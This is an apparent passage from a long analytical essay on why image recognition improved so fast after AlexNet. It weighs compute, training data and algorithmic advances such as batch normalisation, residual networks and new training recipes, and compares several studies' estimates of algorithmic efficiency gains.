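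Karpathy kept the data and the size of the network fixed, but training took almost four times as long, which in 1989 would have meant nearly 12 days instead of three. The error fell from 4.1% to 1.6%, so LeCun's group could have done much better with the hardware it had. Finding the right changes by trial would have been slow, though, because each attempt would have taken days.

More data helped less than the newer methods did. Training the old version of the network on 50,000 digits, about seven times as many as before, left 54 mistakes. Combining that data with the newer methods left 24, compared with 32 for the newer methods on the original data, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. Karpathy concluded that much further progress would have needed a larger network and so a bigger computer. Training AlexNet took about seven million times as many operations as training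 the 1989 network.

### Fewer steps with batch normalisation

Some later methods directly reduced the amount of computing needed. As a network trains, every change in the lower layers changes the numbers that reach the layers above, which then have to readjust. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, dealt with this by rescaling each neuron's inputs within every batch of training images. The program subtracts the batch's mean and divides by its standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by one learned number and adds a second, so that the network can undo the rescaling where that helps.

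Suppose four images give a neuron the inputs 2, 4, 4 and 6. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so the normalised values are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. If training doubles the weights that feed the neuron, the inputs become 4, 8, 8 and 12, but the normalised values stay the same. Training can therefore use a higher learning rate, the factor that sets how far each step moves the weights, with less risk of the numbers growing out of control.

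Ioffe and Szegedy tested the method on a variant of GoogLeNet, the 2014 contest winner, and counted the training steps the network needed before its top-ranked label was correct for 72.2% of the validation images.

| Version | Steps to reach 72.2% | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| Batch normalisation only | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| Batch normalisation, other changes, 5 times the learning rate | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
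| Batch normalisation, other changes, 30 times the learning rate | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

The often-quoted 14-fold saving in training steps comes from the third version. Batch normalisation alone reduced the number of steps by a factor of 2.3. The "other changes" included removing dropout and response normalisation, distorting the photographs less and shuffling them more thoroughly. The shuffling alone raised accuracy by about one percentage point. When Ioffe and Szegedy tried the fivefold learning rate on the original network, its weights grew until the computer could no longer represent them. They don't report testing the remaining changes on the original network, so some of the saving might have been possible without batch normalisation.

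A factor of 14 is still comparable to the 10- to 20-fold speedup that GPUs alone seem to have given over well-programmed CPUs. But the method appeared in February 2015, so it can't explain the contest results up to 2014.

### When deeper networks got worse

More layers mean more arithmetic, so faster chips let researchers try deeper networks. The Microsoft team that won in 2015 (He and colleagues) found that adding layers stopped helping beyond a certain depth. They compared networks of 18 and 34 layers, with and without a new kind of connection. The table gives the top-1 error for each network. The 34-layer networks need twice as much arithmetic per image as the 18-layer ones.

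| | Plain | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 layers | 28.54% | 25.03% |

The deeper plain network also did worse on its training images, so overfitting was not the cause. This is odd, because a 34-layer network could match the 18-layer one's accuracy if it contained the same layers and its remaining layers passed their inputs on unchanged. Training failed to find that solution or anything equally good.

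The remedy was a shortcut around every two or three layers, which adds the input of those layers to their output:

y = F(x) + x

Here x is the input, F(x) is what the layers compute, and y is the output passed to the next block. If the best output for an input of 3 is 3.1, a plain block has to learn to produce 3.1, while a residual block only has to learn the difference, 0.1. If no change to the input would help, training can push the weights towards zero so that the input passes through unchanged. The shortcut has no parameters, and the addition requires negligible computation.

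Shortcuts also help the backward sweep. A plain block multiplies the rate of change by the slope of F, whereas a residual block multiplies it by that slope plus one. With a slope of 0.1, ten plain blocks would divide the rate by ten billion, while ten residual blocks would multiply it by about 2.6. *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) attributes the failure of deep plain networks to vanishing or exploding rates. He and colleagues thought vanishing rates were an unlikely cause, because their plain networks used batch normalisation and the rates they measured stayed at a healthy size. They suspected that such networks learn extremely slowly, but left the question open.

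The follow-up *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016) supports the view that the difficulty lies in training. It tested more elaborate shortcuts that have their own parameters and could in principle learn to act like the simple ones. Networks with these shortcuts had higher training errors than networks with the simple ones.

Kaiming He and colleagues trained the deeper plain network for three times as many steps, and it still did worse than the shallower one. Adding shortcuts cut the deeper network's error by 3.5 points without extra parameters, extra data or noticeably more arithmetic. A residual network with 152 layers used 11.3 billion multiply-and-add steps per image, compared with 15.3 billion for the 16-layer VGG, and had a top-5 error of 5.71%, compared with VGG's 9.33%.

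But 11.3 billion steps is still about 16 times what AlexNet needed, and among residual networks, extra computing did improve accuracy. Going from 34 to 152 layers roughly tripled the arithmetic and lowered the top-5 error from 7.46% to 5.71%. The amount of data could also limit accuracy. On CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 training images, a network with 1,202 layers fitted its training data almost perfectly but had a test error of 7.93%, compared with 6.43% for the best 110-layer network.

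### From one million images to 300 million

Between 2012 and 2015 the contest's main training set stayed at about 1.2 million photographs, so newly labelled data did not cause the fall in the winning error from 16.4% to 3.57% among teams that used only those images. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017), Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues noted that graphics chips had become more powerful and networks larger every year while the largest training set had not grown, and they tested the effect of a much larger one.

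Researchers trained a 101-layer residual network on a Google collection of 300 million images in 18,291 categories, then fine-tuned it on ImageNet. A program had assigned the collection's labels from web pages and users' behaviour, and about 20% were wrong. The network's top-1 accuracy was 79.2% and its top-5 accuracy was 94.7%, compared with 77.5% and 93.9% for the same design trained on ImageNet alone. The Google collection contained near-duplicates of 5,536 of the 50,000 test images, but removing those images from the test made almost no difference.

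A gain of 1.7 points is small for about 250 times as many images. The benefit was clearer in object detection, where the score on the PASCAL VOC benchmark rose from 76.3 to 81.4. When Sun and colleagues trained on 10, 30, 100 and 300 million images, each tenfold increase raised detection scores by roughly the same amount.

Larger networks benefited more from the extra data. On COCO, another detection benchmark, training on the big collection added 3 points for a network with 152 layers and 1.87 for one with 50. Earlier researchers had found that detection stopped improving at 100 million Flickr photographs, and Sun and colleagues suspected that this was because the earlier work used smaller networks, AlexNet and VGG. The network's size appeared to limit the results in all the experiments covered in *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), a survey of such work. *Scaling Vision Transformers*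 (2021) reports that increasing the data further, to nearly 3 billion images, improved results even when the network stayed the same size.

The data experiment also used more computing. Training on the 300 million images took two months on 50 graphics cards, so Sun and colleagues stopped after four of the ten planned passes. Even so, the network trained for about eight times as many steps as the one trained on ImageNet alone, and some of the gain may have come from those extra steps rather than the data. More steps would probably have added little to the ImageNet network, which had already seen its images well over a hundred times.

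These experiments all start from a large dataset, so they can't measure how much ImageNet's first million images contributed. The Toronto team's own test has the same limitation. A single network's top-5 error fell from 18.2% to 16.6% with earlier training on 15 million images, but the network trained this way also had an extra layer. Sun and colleagues cite work in which training on only part of ImageNet hurt results on other tasks. This suggests that a smaller dataset would have made AlexNet less accurate, but it doesn't show by how much.

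### Old networks, new recipes

Researchers changed both the design of their networks and the training recipe from year to year. The recipe includes the number of passes through the training data, the step sizes, the augmentation and the method for updating the weights. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) looked for the best recipe for the 50-layer residual network from 2015, leaving its design essentially unchanged.

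| Recipe | Passes | Training image size | Top-1 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2015 | 90 | 224 pixels | 24.7% |
| Short | 100 | 160 pixels | 21.9% |
| Medium | 300 | 224 pixels | 20.2% |
| Long | 600 | 224 pixels | 19.6% |

The new recipes included Mixup, which blends two photographs and trains the network to recognise both, and CutMix, which pastes a piece of one photograph into another. When Wightman and colleagues repeated the medium recipe with 100 different random starts, accuracy typically varied by only about 0.1 points, so chance does not explain the differences in the table.

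The short recipe shows the effect of method most clearly. Its images had about half as many pixels, so 100 passes took a little over half the arithmetic of the original 90, yet the error fell by 2.8 points. The long recipe cut the error by a further 2.3 points, but training took 110 hours on four V100 cards instead of 15. It also used about 22 gigabytes of memory on each card, seven times what a GTX 580 had, so no one could have run it in that form in 2012.

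With the long training recipe, the 50-layer network had a lower error rate than the 21.4% that He and colleagues reported for 152 layers in 2015, even though they averaged predictions over ten crops of each image. Better training could apparently have produced some of the gains that researchers credited to deeper designs.

Wightman and colleagues write accuracy as a function of three things:

accuracy = f(architecture, training recipe, noise)

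When inventors train a new design with a new recipe and compare it with an old published score, the gain reflects both changes. Using the same training recipe for both designs helps, but it doesn't fully isolate the effect of the design, because a recipe can suit one design better than another. Kaiming He and colleagues trained their plain and residual networks in the same way, so a recipe made for plain networks might have narrowed the gap, though this is unproven. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown used similar retraining to estimate how fast algorithms improved.

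### What an ablation cannot divide

An ablation measures the value of a part within one system. The table of plain and residual networks shows how much that value can depend on the rest of the system. Moving from the plain 18-layer network to the residual 34-layer one cuts the error by 2.91 points. If the shortcuts are added first, they account for 0.06 points of the cut and the extra layers for 2.85. If the layers are added first, they raise the error by 0.60 points, and the shortcuts then cut it by 3.51. The extra layers add computing and the shortcuts are an algorithmic idea, so nearly all the improvement can be attributed to either one, depending on the order.

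Different parts can also do the same job. Cireşan and colleagues used NORB, a set of stereo pictures of toy-like objects, to test two changes, shifting the training images at random and adding fixed filters that bring out contrast.

| | No fixed filters | Fixed filters |
|---|---|---|
| No shifts | 7.86% | 3.94% |
| Random shifts | 4.71% | 2.53% |

On their own, the shifts cut the error by 3.15 points and the filters by 3.92. Together they cut it by 5.33 points, so adding up the separate ablations, which gives 7.07, would overstate the total.

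Later inventions can also change how much an earlier part matters. Response normalisation improved AlexNet's accuracy by more than a percentage point, but Ioffe and Szegedy found it unnecessary once they had batch normalisation. With S-shaped neurons, their original network never rose above chance, while the version with batch normalisation reached 69.8% accuracy. ReLUs would therefore have seemed indispensable in a test on the original network, but would have added only a few points in a test on the batch-normalised version.

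Ablations also don't measure the time and computation needed to find the parts. Cireşan and colleagues wrote in 2011 that researchers typically chose the building blocks of convolutional networks by trial and error, and that computing speed was still a limiting factor. The four NORB averages above come from 250 training runs, including the 100 described earlier, which would have taken years on the team's CPU. LeCun (2019) writes in *Deep Learning Hardware* that available hardware and software tools have greatly influenced progress in neural networks.

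Some problems only become visible when machines are fast enough to train large networks. Nobody could have noticed that a plain 34-layer network does worse than an 18-layer one on ImageNet before it was practical to train networks that deep, and Karpathy judged that residual connections and batch normalisation matter only in networks far larger than the one from 1989. Even in 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues chose the layout of their 50-, 101- and 152-layer networks partly to limit training time. They gave each block a narrow middle layer to reduce computation, although deeper networks without this narrow layer also gained accuracy.

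## Statistical studies that divide the credit among compute, data and algorithms

An ablation tests one change to one network. To explain several years of progress, researchers have also gathered results from many networks and estimated how much of the improvement came from training compute (the total FLOP used to train a network), more training images and better algorithms. Three such studies of image recognition estimate that, after 2012, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every 9 to 16 months. The studies differ more on how much of the overall improvement came from algorithms. The most detailed one attributes about two-thirds of the improvement between AlexNet and a 2015 residual network to algorithms and one-third to compute. None of the three measures the 2012 jump itself. Recent experiments on language models also raise doubts about whether the contributions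 of algorithms and compute can be separated at all.

### Reaching AlexNet's accuracy with less arithmetic

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, held accuracy fixed and measured how much compute later networks needed to reach it. Their target was AlexNet's top-5 accuracy, which they put at 79.1%. They trained public re-implementations of well-known networks on ImageNet and calculated

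training compute = FLOP per image × images per pass × passes needed to reach the target

Each network in the table needed less compute than any earlier network tested. The factors show the saving in compute compared with AlexNet, so a factor below 1 means the network needed more than AlexNet.

| Network | Year | Saving in passes | Saving in arithmetic per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
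| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet, version 2 | 2018 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet did 2.6 times as much arithmetic per image as AlexNet but needed only an eleventh as many passes through the training data to reach the target. By 2019, reaching it took 44 times less compute than AlexNet had needed, which Hernandez and Brown describe as a halving every 16 months. Over the same seven years, Moore's law, a doubling every two years, would have made chips 11 times better.

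Only GoogLeNet's saving in compute falls within the contest years. None of the 2015 and 2016 networks that Hernandez and Brown tested beat it, so progress on this measure stopped for about three years. Yet residual networks cut the winning contest error by nearly half in 2015. The measure misses most of their benefit because its target is AlexNet's accuracy, and they could reach far higher.

Some of the 44-fold saving also comes from fitting a network's size and training schedule to an easy accuracy target. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and stopping there would have reduced the saving to 30-fold. Under the usual training schedule, many of the later networks hit the target on the 31st pass, when the step size dropped tenfold. Hernandez and Brown used a smoother schedule, which often raised the measured saving by a factor of two to four but made little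 difference to final accuracy. Shrinking a 50-layer residual network (ResNet-50) to suit the target made it 2.1 times more efficient.

Hernandez and Brown still think a factor of 44 is probably too low. Their copy of AlexNet started from better initial weights than the original, and the designers of the later networks had tuned them for high final accuracy rather than for reaching AlexNet's accuracy quickly.

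### Easy and hard targets

The share of progress credited to algorithms depends on the accuracy chosen as the target, because any network design's accuracy levels off no matter how much compute is added. If old networks could reach the target with a little more compute, better algorithms seem to have saved little. If the target is close to the old networks' limit, they would need an enormous amount of compute to reach it, and nearly all the progress looks algorithmic.

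Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated how quickly the compute requirement halved at different levels of top-1 accuracy:

| Target accuracy | Months for the compute needed to halve |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 |
| 70% | 7.46 |
| 80% | 6.71 |
| 84% | 5.35 |
| 88% | 0.67 |

They warn that the answer can vary by a factor of ten depending on the target accuracy, but nearly all of that variation comes from the last row. Its target of 88% is slightly above what a leading network of 2021 achieved without extra training images. Between AlexNet's 63% and the 79% of the best residual network in 2015, the choice of target changes the estimate by only about a month. Hernandez and Brown also found similar rates at two levels of accuracy, 16 months for AlexNet's and 17 for ResNet-50's. The warning therefore applies less to the contest years than to later ones, provided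 that progress was steady. The figures in the table assume steady progress, but the gap between GoogLeNet and MobileNet suggests that it was uneven.

### One equation for 124 networks

Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a single equation to 124 networks tested on ImageNet, so they did not have to choose a target. They extended a dataset that Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues had collected for *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020). They took at most three networks from each paper and left out re-implementations and networks designed by automated search. Most papers did not report training compute, so Erdil and Besiroglu estimated it by counting operations or by multiplying training time by chip speed. Their total for AlexNet matches the layer-by-layer count given earlier.

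Their model of top-1 accuracy is

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. C stands for effective compute and D for effective data. With the fitted values, they are

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images)

Compute and the number of images are multiples of AlexNet's, and ln is the natural logarithm. The full model also adds random variation to the log-odds of the accuracy, ln(p/(1 − p)).

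For AlexNet, the year terms and both logarithms are zero, so the predicted accuracy is 0.709 × 0.856, or 60.7%, a little below the 63% it achieved. Because the model multiplies the two terms, a shortage of either compute or data limits the result. With ImageNet's images and the methods of 2012, σ(D) stays at 0.856 however large the compute, so predicted accuracy cannot exceed about 86%. This ceiling explains why the halving time falls sharply for a target of 88%.

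The pace of algorithmic progress can be calculated from the two middle numbers in the C equation. Halving the compute lowers C by 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107. A year of better methods raises C by 0.159, so about eight months of progress offsets the halving. Erdil and Besiroglu refit the model to resampled versions of their data and got an average of nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Algorithms could therefore have made training 1.4 to 10 times more efficient each year. The year term in D is too small to distinguish from zero, which suggests that better methods mainly got more out of compute and little more out of the images.

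### Sharing out the gain

The previous section showed that the credit for residual networks depends on whether the extra layers or the shortcuts are counted first. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, deals with this by averaging each one's credit over every possible order.

Suppose a network uses methods that are three years newer than AlexNet's and ten times the compute, with the same images. The fitted equation predicts these accuracies:

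| | Methods of 2012 | Methods of 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's compute | 60.7% | 68.8% |
| Ten times the compute | 66.4% | 73.2% |

If the new methods are added first, they add 8.1 points and the compute then adds 4.4. If the compute is added first, it adds 5.7 points and the methods then add 6.8. Averaging the two orders gives the methods about 7.4 points and the compute about 5.1, or roughly 60% and 40% of the gain. If the number of images also changes, there are six orders to average.

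Erdil and Besiroglu report the following shares for real networks. ResNeXt-101 is a later variant of the residual networks, and BiT-L and ViT-e are newer networks trained on far more images.

| Comparison | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | No change |
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 29.3% | No change |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
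| ResNet-50 to BiT-L | 30.7% | 47.3% | 22.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |

Algorithms account for most of the gain in the early years, and compute accounts for more than algorithms later. Data accounts for none of the gain in the first two comparisons because the training set had not grown, but the images may still have been important.

The split of credit for the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50 is less certain than its three significant figures imply. The model uses the year as a stand-in for algorithms, so it credits them with any improvement over time that did not come from more compute or more images. It also assumes that methods improved at the same rate every year. Erdil and Besiroglu say that their data are too thin to test this and come mostly from later years, so the credit for 2012 to 2015 depends heavily on a rate estimated from networks built afterwards.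 The algorithms' share would be too low if methods improved faster than that in the early years, and too high if they improved more slowly.

Their table of results also seems to contain a mistake. It gives the drop in error from AlexNet to ResNet-50 as 23.7 points, but its other rows imply 13.8. The shares probably still hold, because the fitted equation gives roughly the same 65:35 split if ResNet-50 used about six times AlexNet's compute, which is plausible.

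Erdil and Besiroglu give two reasons for finding faster progress than Hernandez and Brown did. The first is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target. The second is that their own method includes gains from better GPU software, which would also benefit re-implementations of old networks. The second reason is less convincing, because a faster library of the kind described earlier shortens training without changing the number of operations, so it could affect only compute estimates derived from training time.

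Erdil and Besiroglu's broader conclusion, that algorithms and compute mattered about equally over the whole decade, resembles findings in other areas of computing, such as those in Katja Grace's 2013 study of six fields. They also cite a more direct test by Thorsten Koch and colleagues, who ran old and new optimisation programs on old and new computers. The computers had become about 20 times faster, while the programs had become about 9 times faster on one class of problem and about 50 times faster on another.

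### What a start in 2012 leaves out

AlexNet is the baseline in these studies, so they do not measure the improvement AlexNet itself brought. Hernandez and Brown acknowledge this and believe it makes their figure an underestimate of algorithmic progress. They did not try to estimate how much compute earlier systems would have needed to match AlexNet, which would be necessary to measure that improvement. For comparison, they say that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing network, to the level of the Go program AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute. They suggest that first-time achievements of this sort might represent a 100-fold gain or more, but that is a guess.

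It may not make sense to ask how much compute the switch from hand-designed features to a convolutional network saved. If more compute could never have brought the error of hand-designed features down to AlexNet's, the saving would be infinite. The 2012 baseline leaves out this switch, the one-off speed-up from moving training to graphics chips, and the benefit of having ImageNet at all. Including them would give more credit to algorithms, compute and data respectively, so the omissions do not mean that algorithms alone deserve more.

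### Cheaper chips or bigger budgets?

A network can use more compute because chips have become cheaper or because its makers have spent more money, and Erdil and Besiroglu's 35.1% figure covers both. Thompson and colleagues report that for decades before deep learning took off, the compute used by neural networks grew in line with hardware performance, so the cost of training stayed roughly stable. After 2012, the compute used by the most advanced systems grew about tenfold a year, far faster than chips improved. Much of that growth came from "running models for more time on more machines".

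In their examples, training AlexNet took about 11 GPU-days. In 2017, training ResNeXt-101 took eight GPUs more than ten days, or over 80 GPU-days. That was a sevenfold increase in chip time, before counting any improvement in the chips. In 2019, training NoisyStudent took about 1,000 of Google's specialised chips six days.

Hernandez and Brown make a similar division for the largest AI training runs of any kind, whose compute grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Moore's law would account for a factor of about 8 over those six years, and larger budgets and running more chips in parallel for the remaining factor of nearly 40,000. The ratio does not apply to image recognition before 2016, because those runs included game-playing systems far more expensive than any contest entry. But it shows that the share of credit given to compute can be much larger than the share due to cheaper hardware.

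Counting operations can also understate how much cheaper training became. In a public competition that began in 2017, the cost of training a network to ResNet-50's accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year. This 184-fold drop came from better algorithms, newer chips, lower cloud prices and software that made fuller use of the hardware. Hernandez and Brown, who measured training in FLOP, found only a tenfold saving at the same accuracy over about four years.

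### Why Thompson and colleagues give compute more credit

Thompson and colleagues went through 1,058 papers in five areas of deep learning and looked for a relation between performance and computing power. For ImageNet, they mostly used the arithmetic needed to run one image through a network, because few papers gave enough detail to work out the total for training. Their fitted line is

error = constant × compute^(−0.11)

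On this line, halving the error takes more than 500 times as much compute. They estimate that compute grows as the ninth power of performance, with a 95% interval from the 7th to the 13.9th power. At the ends of that interval, halving the error would take about 130 or 15,000 times as much compute. When they instead estimated the hardware used in training, from the number of chips, their speed and the training time, the power was about 14.

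They compare these results with a theoretical minimum of the fourth power. They argue that halving the prediction error takes at least four times as many training examples. A network with more parameters than examples must grow with the data, so it also needs four times as many parameters. Training compute depends on the number of examples multiplied by the number of parameters, so it rises at least 16-fold (2⁴).

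Thompson and colleagues found that differences in compute explained 43% of the variance in ImageNet performance. Adding a term for the year explained another 12% without weakening the effect of compute. On these numbers, compute looks more than three times as important as algorithms. Erdil and Besiroglu, however, found algorithms nearly twice as important as compute for the first step after AlexNet.

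Most of the disagreement probably arises because the studies measure different things. A share of variance describes why some published networks beat others, including networks from the same year. If half the designers in one year build small networks for phones and the other half large ones for servers, compute will explain much of the spread in their results even though no time has passed. Erdil and Besiroglu instead ask why a particular network from 2015 beats one from 2012.

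Thompson and colleagues' line can also give a rough answer to the second question. The 152-layer residual network used about 16 times as much arithmetic per image as AlexNet. Based on the line, that increase should have cut the top-1 error from AlexNet's 36.7% to about 27%. The actual figure was 21.4%, so compute would account for a little over 60% of the fall. The comparison is loose because AlexNet's 36.7% comes from seven averaged networks with extra training images, but the estimated share for compute is larger than under the Shapley method.

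The studies' estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress are closer together. Thompson and colleagues' year term equates three years of better algorithms with a tenfold increase in compute, which implies that the compute required halves every 11 months. That lies between Hernandez and Brown's 16 months and Erdil and Besiroglu's nine. But Thompson and colleagues add that finding better algorithms may also take more computing power. If so, some of the progress that the other studies attribute to algorithms is also due to compute.

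### When a better algorithm needs a bigger computer

Most of these calculations treat algorithmic progress as a multiplier on compute. They assume that a method that doubles efficiency does so for small and large training runs alike. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this assumption on language models and found that it does not hold for the largest advance they studied.

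One study started from an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. It removed the main innovations of the period from a small model, one at a time, and found that most had improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, including the change of basic design, they improved it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7, so the improvements overlapped.

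The change of design was from the LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time while updating a memory, to the Transformer, introduced in 2017, which can compare many words in a passage at once. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes and measured how badly each predicted the next word. After subtracting the part of the error that no model could remove, they found that it fell with compute as

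LSTM: error = constant × compute^(−0.067)

Transformer: error = constant × compute^(−0.093)

The Transformer's error falls faster than the LSTM's as compute increases, so its advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match the Transformer at a fairly high error, and 29 times as much at a lower error. Extrapolating the fitted lines to 2017 training budgets gives a factor of about 77. At 2023 budgets, the total gain from all the innovations reviewed is 3,360-fold. In logarithmic terms, 88% of that gain comes from two changes whose benefit depends on scale: the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

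The measured rate of progress then depends on what the new models are compared with. Suppose each new model is a Transformer larger than the last, with an addition that doubles its efficiency at any size. Efficiency seems to grow by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, because the Transformer's advantage over them widens with size. The growth rate is zero if the comparison is with ordinary Transformers, because the gain is always twofold.

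These results have a large margin of error. The models had at most 29 million parameters, and the estimates for 2023 extrapolate to compute budgets roughly 100,000 times as large as those in the experiments. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction moves the total gain from 3,360-fold to as little as 485-fold or as much as 35,860-fold, and a less favourable version of the same check gives a range from 17-fold to about 2-million-fold. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap with the Transformer. The finding that the Transformer's advantage grew across the sizes tested is much better supported than the 88% figure.

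### Did scale produce the algorithms, or the reverse?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, study whether AI systems could speed up their own development, and so need to know whether algorithms can advance without more compute. In an appendix, they accept that the usual formula, capability = algorithms × compute, is wrong. They give an extreme alternative:

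capability = (the smaller of algorithms and compute) × compute

Suppose compute and algorithms both rise from 10 to 100, raising capability from 100 to 10,000. Under the usual formula, each contributes a tenfold gain, whichever improves first. Under the alternative, better algorithms achieve nothing until compute has grown. If algorithms improve first, compute gets credit for the entire 100-fold gain, and if compute grows first, each gets credit for a tenfold gain. On a logarithmic scale, the Shapley method would give algorithms a quarter of the credit and compute three-quarters. The shares still add up to 100%, but the algorithms' share would fall to zero if compute stopped growing.

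Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. With a fixed amount of compute, they would have had little reason to look for such methods and no way to test them, and might have concentrated on getting more out of small training runs, as some university laboratories do. If so, the experiments show which algorithms people chose to develop, but are much weaker evidence of how far algorithms could have advanced on the same machines. Nobody has observed this scenario, and they present the argument as a possibility.

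For image recognition, the best evidence that an algorithm's benefit can depend on scale comes from residual networks. Their shortcuts barely helped an 18-layer network but greatly improved a 34-layer one, so researchers limited to small networks would have gained almost nothing from them. Erdil and Besiroglu also point out that when Karpathy tried a miniature Transformer on the 1989 digit task, with no more compute than the original network, it performed poorly.

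Other advances helped at every scale that researchers tested. Hernandez and Brown found that, for any amount of training compute, GoogLeNet was more accurate than AlexNet, and ResNet-50 was more accurate than VGG-11, a smaller relative of the 16-layer VGG. In Karpathy's rebuild of the 1989 network, newer methods also removed most of the mistakes without enlarging the network. So vision had both kinds of progress between 2012 and 2016. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that scale-dependent methods supplied most of the progress in language, but it is conjecture that the same was true of vision. Erdil and Besiroglu's equation cannot test this, because it assumes that a year of better methods is equivalent to the same multiple of compute for every network.

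A correction proposed for language models might also matter for vision. Gundlach and colleagues cite Parker Whitfill's argument that developers with more efficient methods also tend to use more compute, which makes the two hard to separate in historical data. Correcting for this could cut the estimated progress in language models by about a factor of ten. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimates rely on the same kind of historical data and do not include this correction.

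### Current estimates

The next table gives each estimate as the factor by which better algorithms reduce the compute needed each year. The language figures come mainly from a collection by Cunningham and colleagues, which includes a 2025 estimate by Whitfill and colleagues and a 2026 estimate by Ho alone. "First stage" refers to the initial training on large amounts of text, and "all stages" adds the later training that makes a model more useful.

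| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Images, AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times |
| Thompson and colleagues | Images, year term in a regression | 2.2 times |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Images, 124 networks | 2.5 times (1.4 to 10) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language, first stage, small scale | 1.5 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language, first stage, largest scale | 2.1 to 2.5 times |
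| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language, first stage | 3 times |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Language, all stages | 3.5 times |
| Ho, 2026 | Language, all stages | 10 times |

The two values for the largest scale differ because Gundlach and colleagues' own total works out at 2.1 times a year, while Cunningham and colleagues quote 2.5.

Small differences in the yearly rate add up over the three years between AlexNet and the residual networks. The three image studies imply that better algorithms cut the compute needed over that period by a factor of about 5, 10 or 16. The arithmetic per image in the winning networks grew about 16-fold over the same period, so algorithms contributed about as much as this growth or considerably less, depending on the study.

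## Researchers' accounts, surveys and the argument from history

Statistical studies of the boom start from AlexNet's win, so they cannot be used to compare its causes. Most of the people involved think the field had lacked computing power and data more than new ideas. In a 2016 survey, machine-learning researchers judged cheaper hardware about as important to the previous decade's progress as better algorithms. Networks trained on graphics chips also improved speech recognition using recordings that were about twenty years old, so that improvement did not require new data. Without gaming chips, the leap in vision would probably still have happened, but some years later and inside a large company.

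### What the participants credit

In lectures in the mid-2010s, Geoffrey Hinton, who supervised the AlexNet work, gave four reasons why backpropagation had earlier disappointed people. He said that labelled datasets had been thousands of times too small, computers millions of times too slow, and that researchers had chosen the starting weights badly and used the wrong kind of neuron.

His figure for computers is about right. Training the 1989 digit reader took roughly 67 billion operations over three days, or about 260,000 FLOP/s. AlexNet's two cards averaged about 10¹² FLOP/s, nearly four million times as fast. His figure for data is too high if applied to the contest, whose 1.2 million photographs were only about 165 times as many as the 7,291 digits used in 1989. The other two reasons he gave are algorithmic problems that researchers could have fixed without faster chips. But in Karpathy's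 rebuild of the 1989 network, the newer kind of neuron made no substantial difference by itself, so a researcher who had tried it then might well have dropped it.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who worked on IDSIA's networks, puts even more weight on hardware. He wrote in his 2014 survey that computers with GPUs had a million times the power of desktop machines from the early 1990s, enough to train somewhat deeper networks by traditional methods in a reasonable time. His group had tested this idea in *Deep, Big, Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010). They used ordinary backpropagation to train a plain network, without convolution, on a well-known set of digits, and got a record error of 0.35%. They credited many layers, many neurons, distorted copies of the training images, and graphics cards. The algorithm and the digits were old, so this is good evidence for the hardware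 explanation, though only on an easy task.

Fei-Fei Li stresses data. "Pre-ImageNet, people did not believe in data," she said in an interview quoted by Understanding AI, and a mentor told her in 2007 that she had taken the idea much too far. Yet her memoir shows that the data achieved little alone. After a support vector machine won the 2011 contest, the second win for that method, with a small improvement, she began to wonder whether ImageNet was too much for most algorithms. She now describes AlexNet as the first time that neural networks, big data and GPU computing came together. Whether it was the first is debatable, because IDSIA had already used GPUs to train networks on 939,000 images of Chinese characters.

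Each account suits the researcher who gives it. Hinton had defended neural networks for decades, and if slow computers caused their failures, the idea itself was not at fault. If the algorithms were old, as Schmidhuber says, the credit goes to earlier inventors, some of them in his own laboratory. Li built the dataset she credits. But self-interest does not explain how much they agree. Hinton and Schmidhuber have long disputed who deserves credit for deep learning, yet both say that computers had been about a million times too slow or more, and Li credits GPUs as well as her own data.

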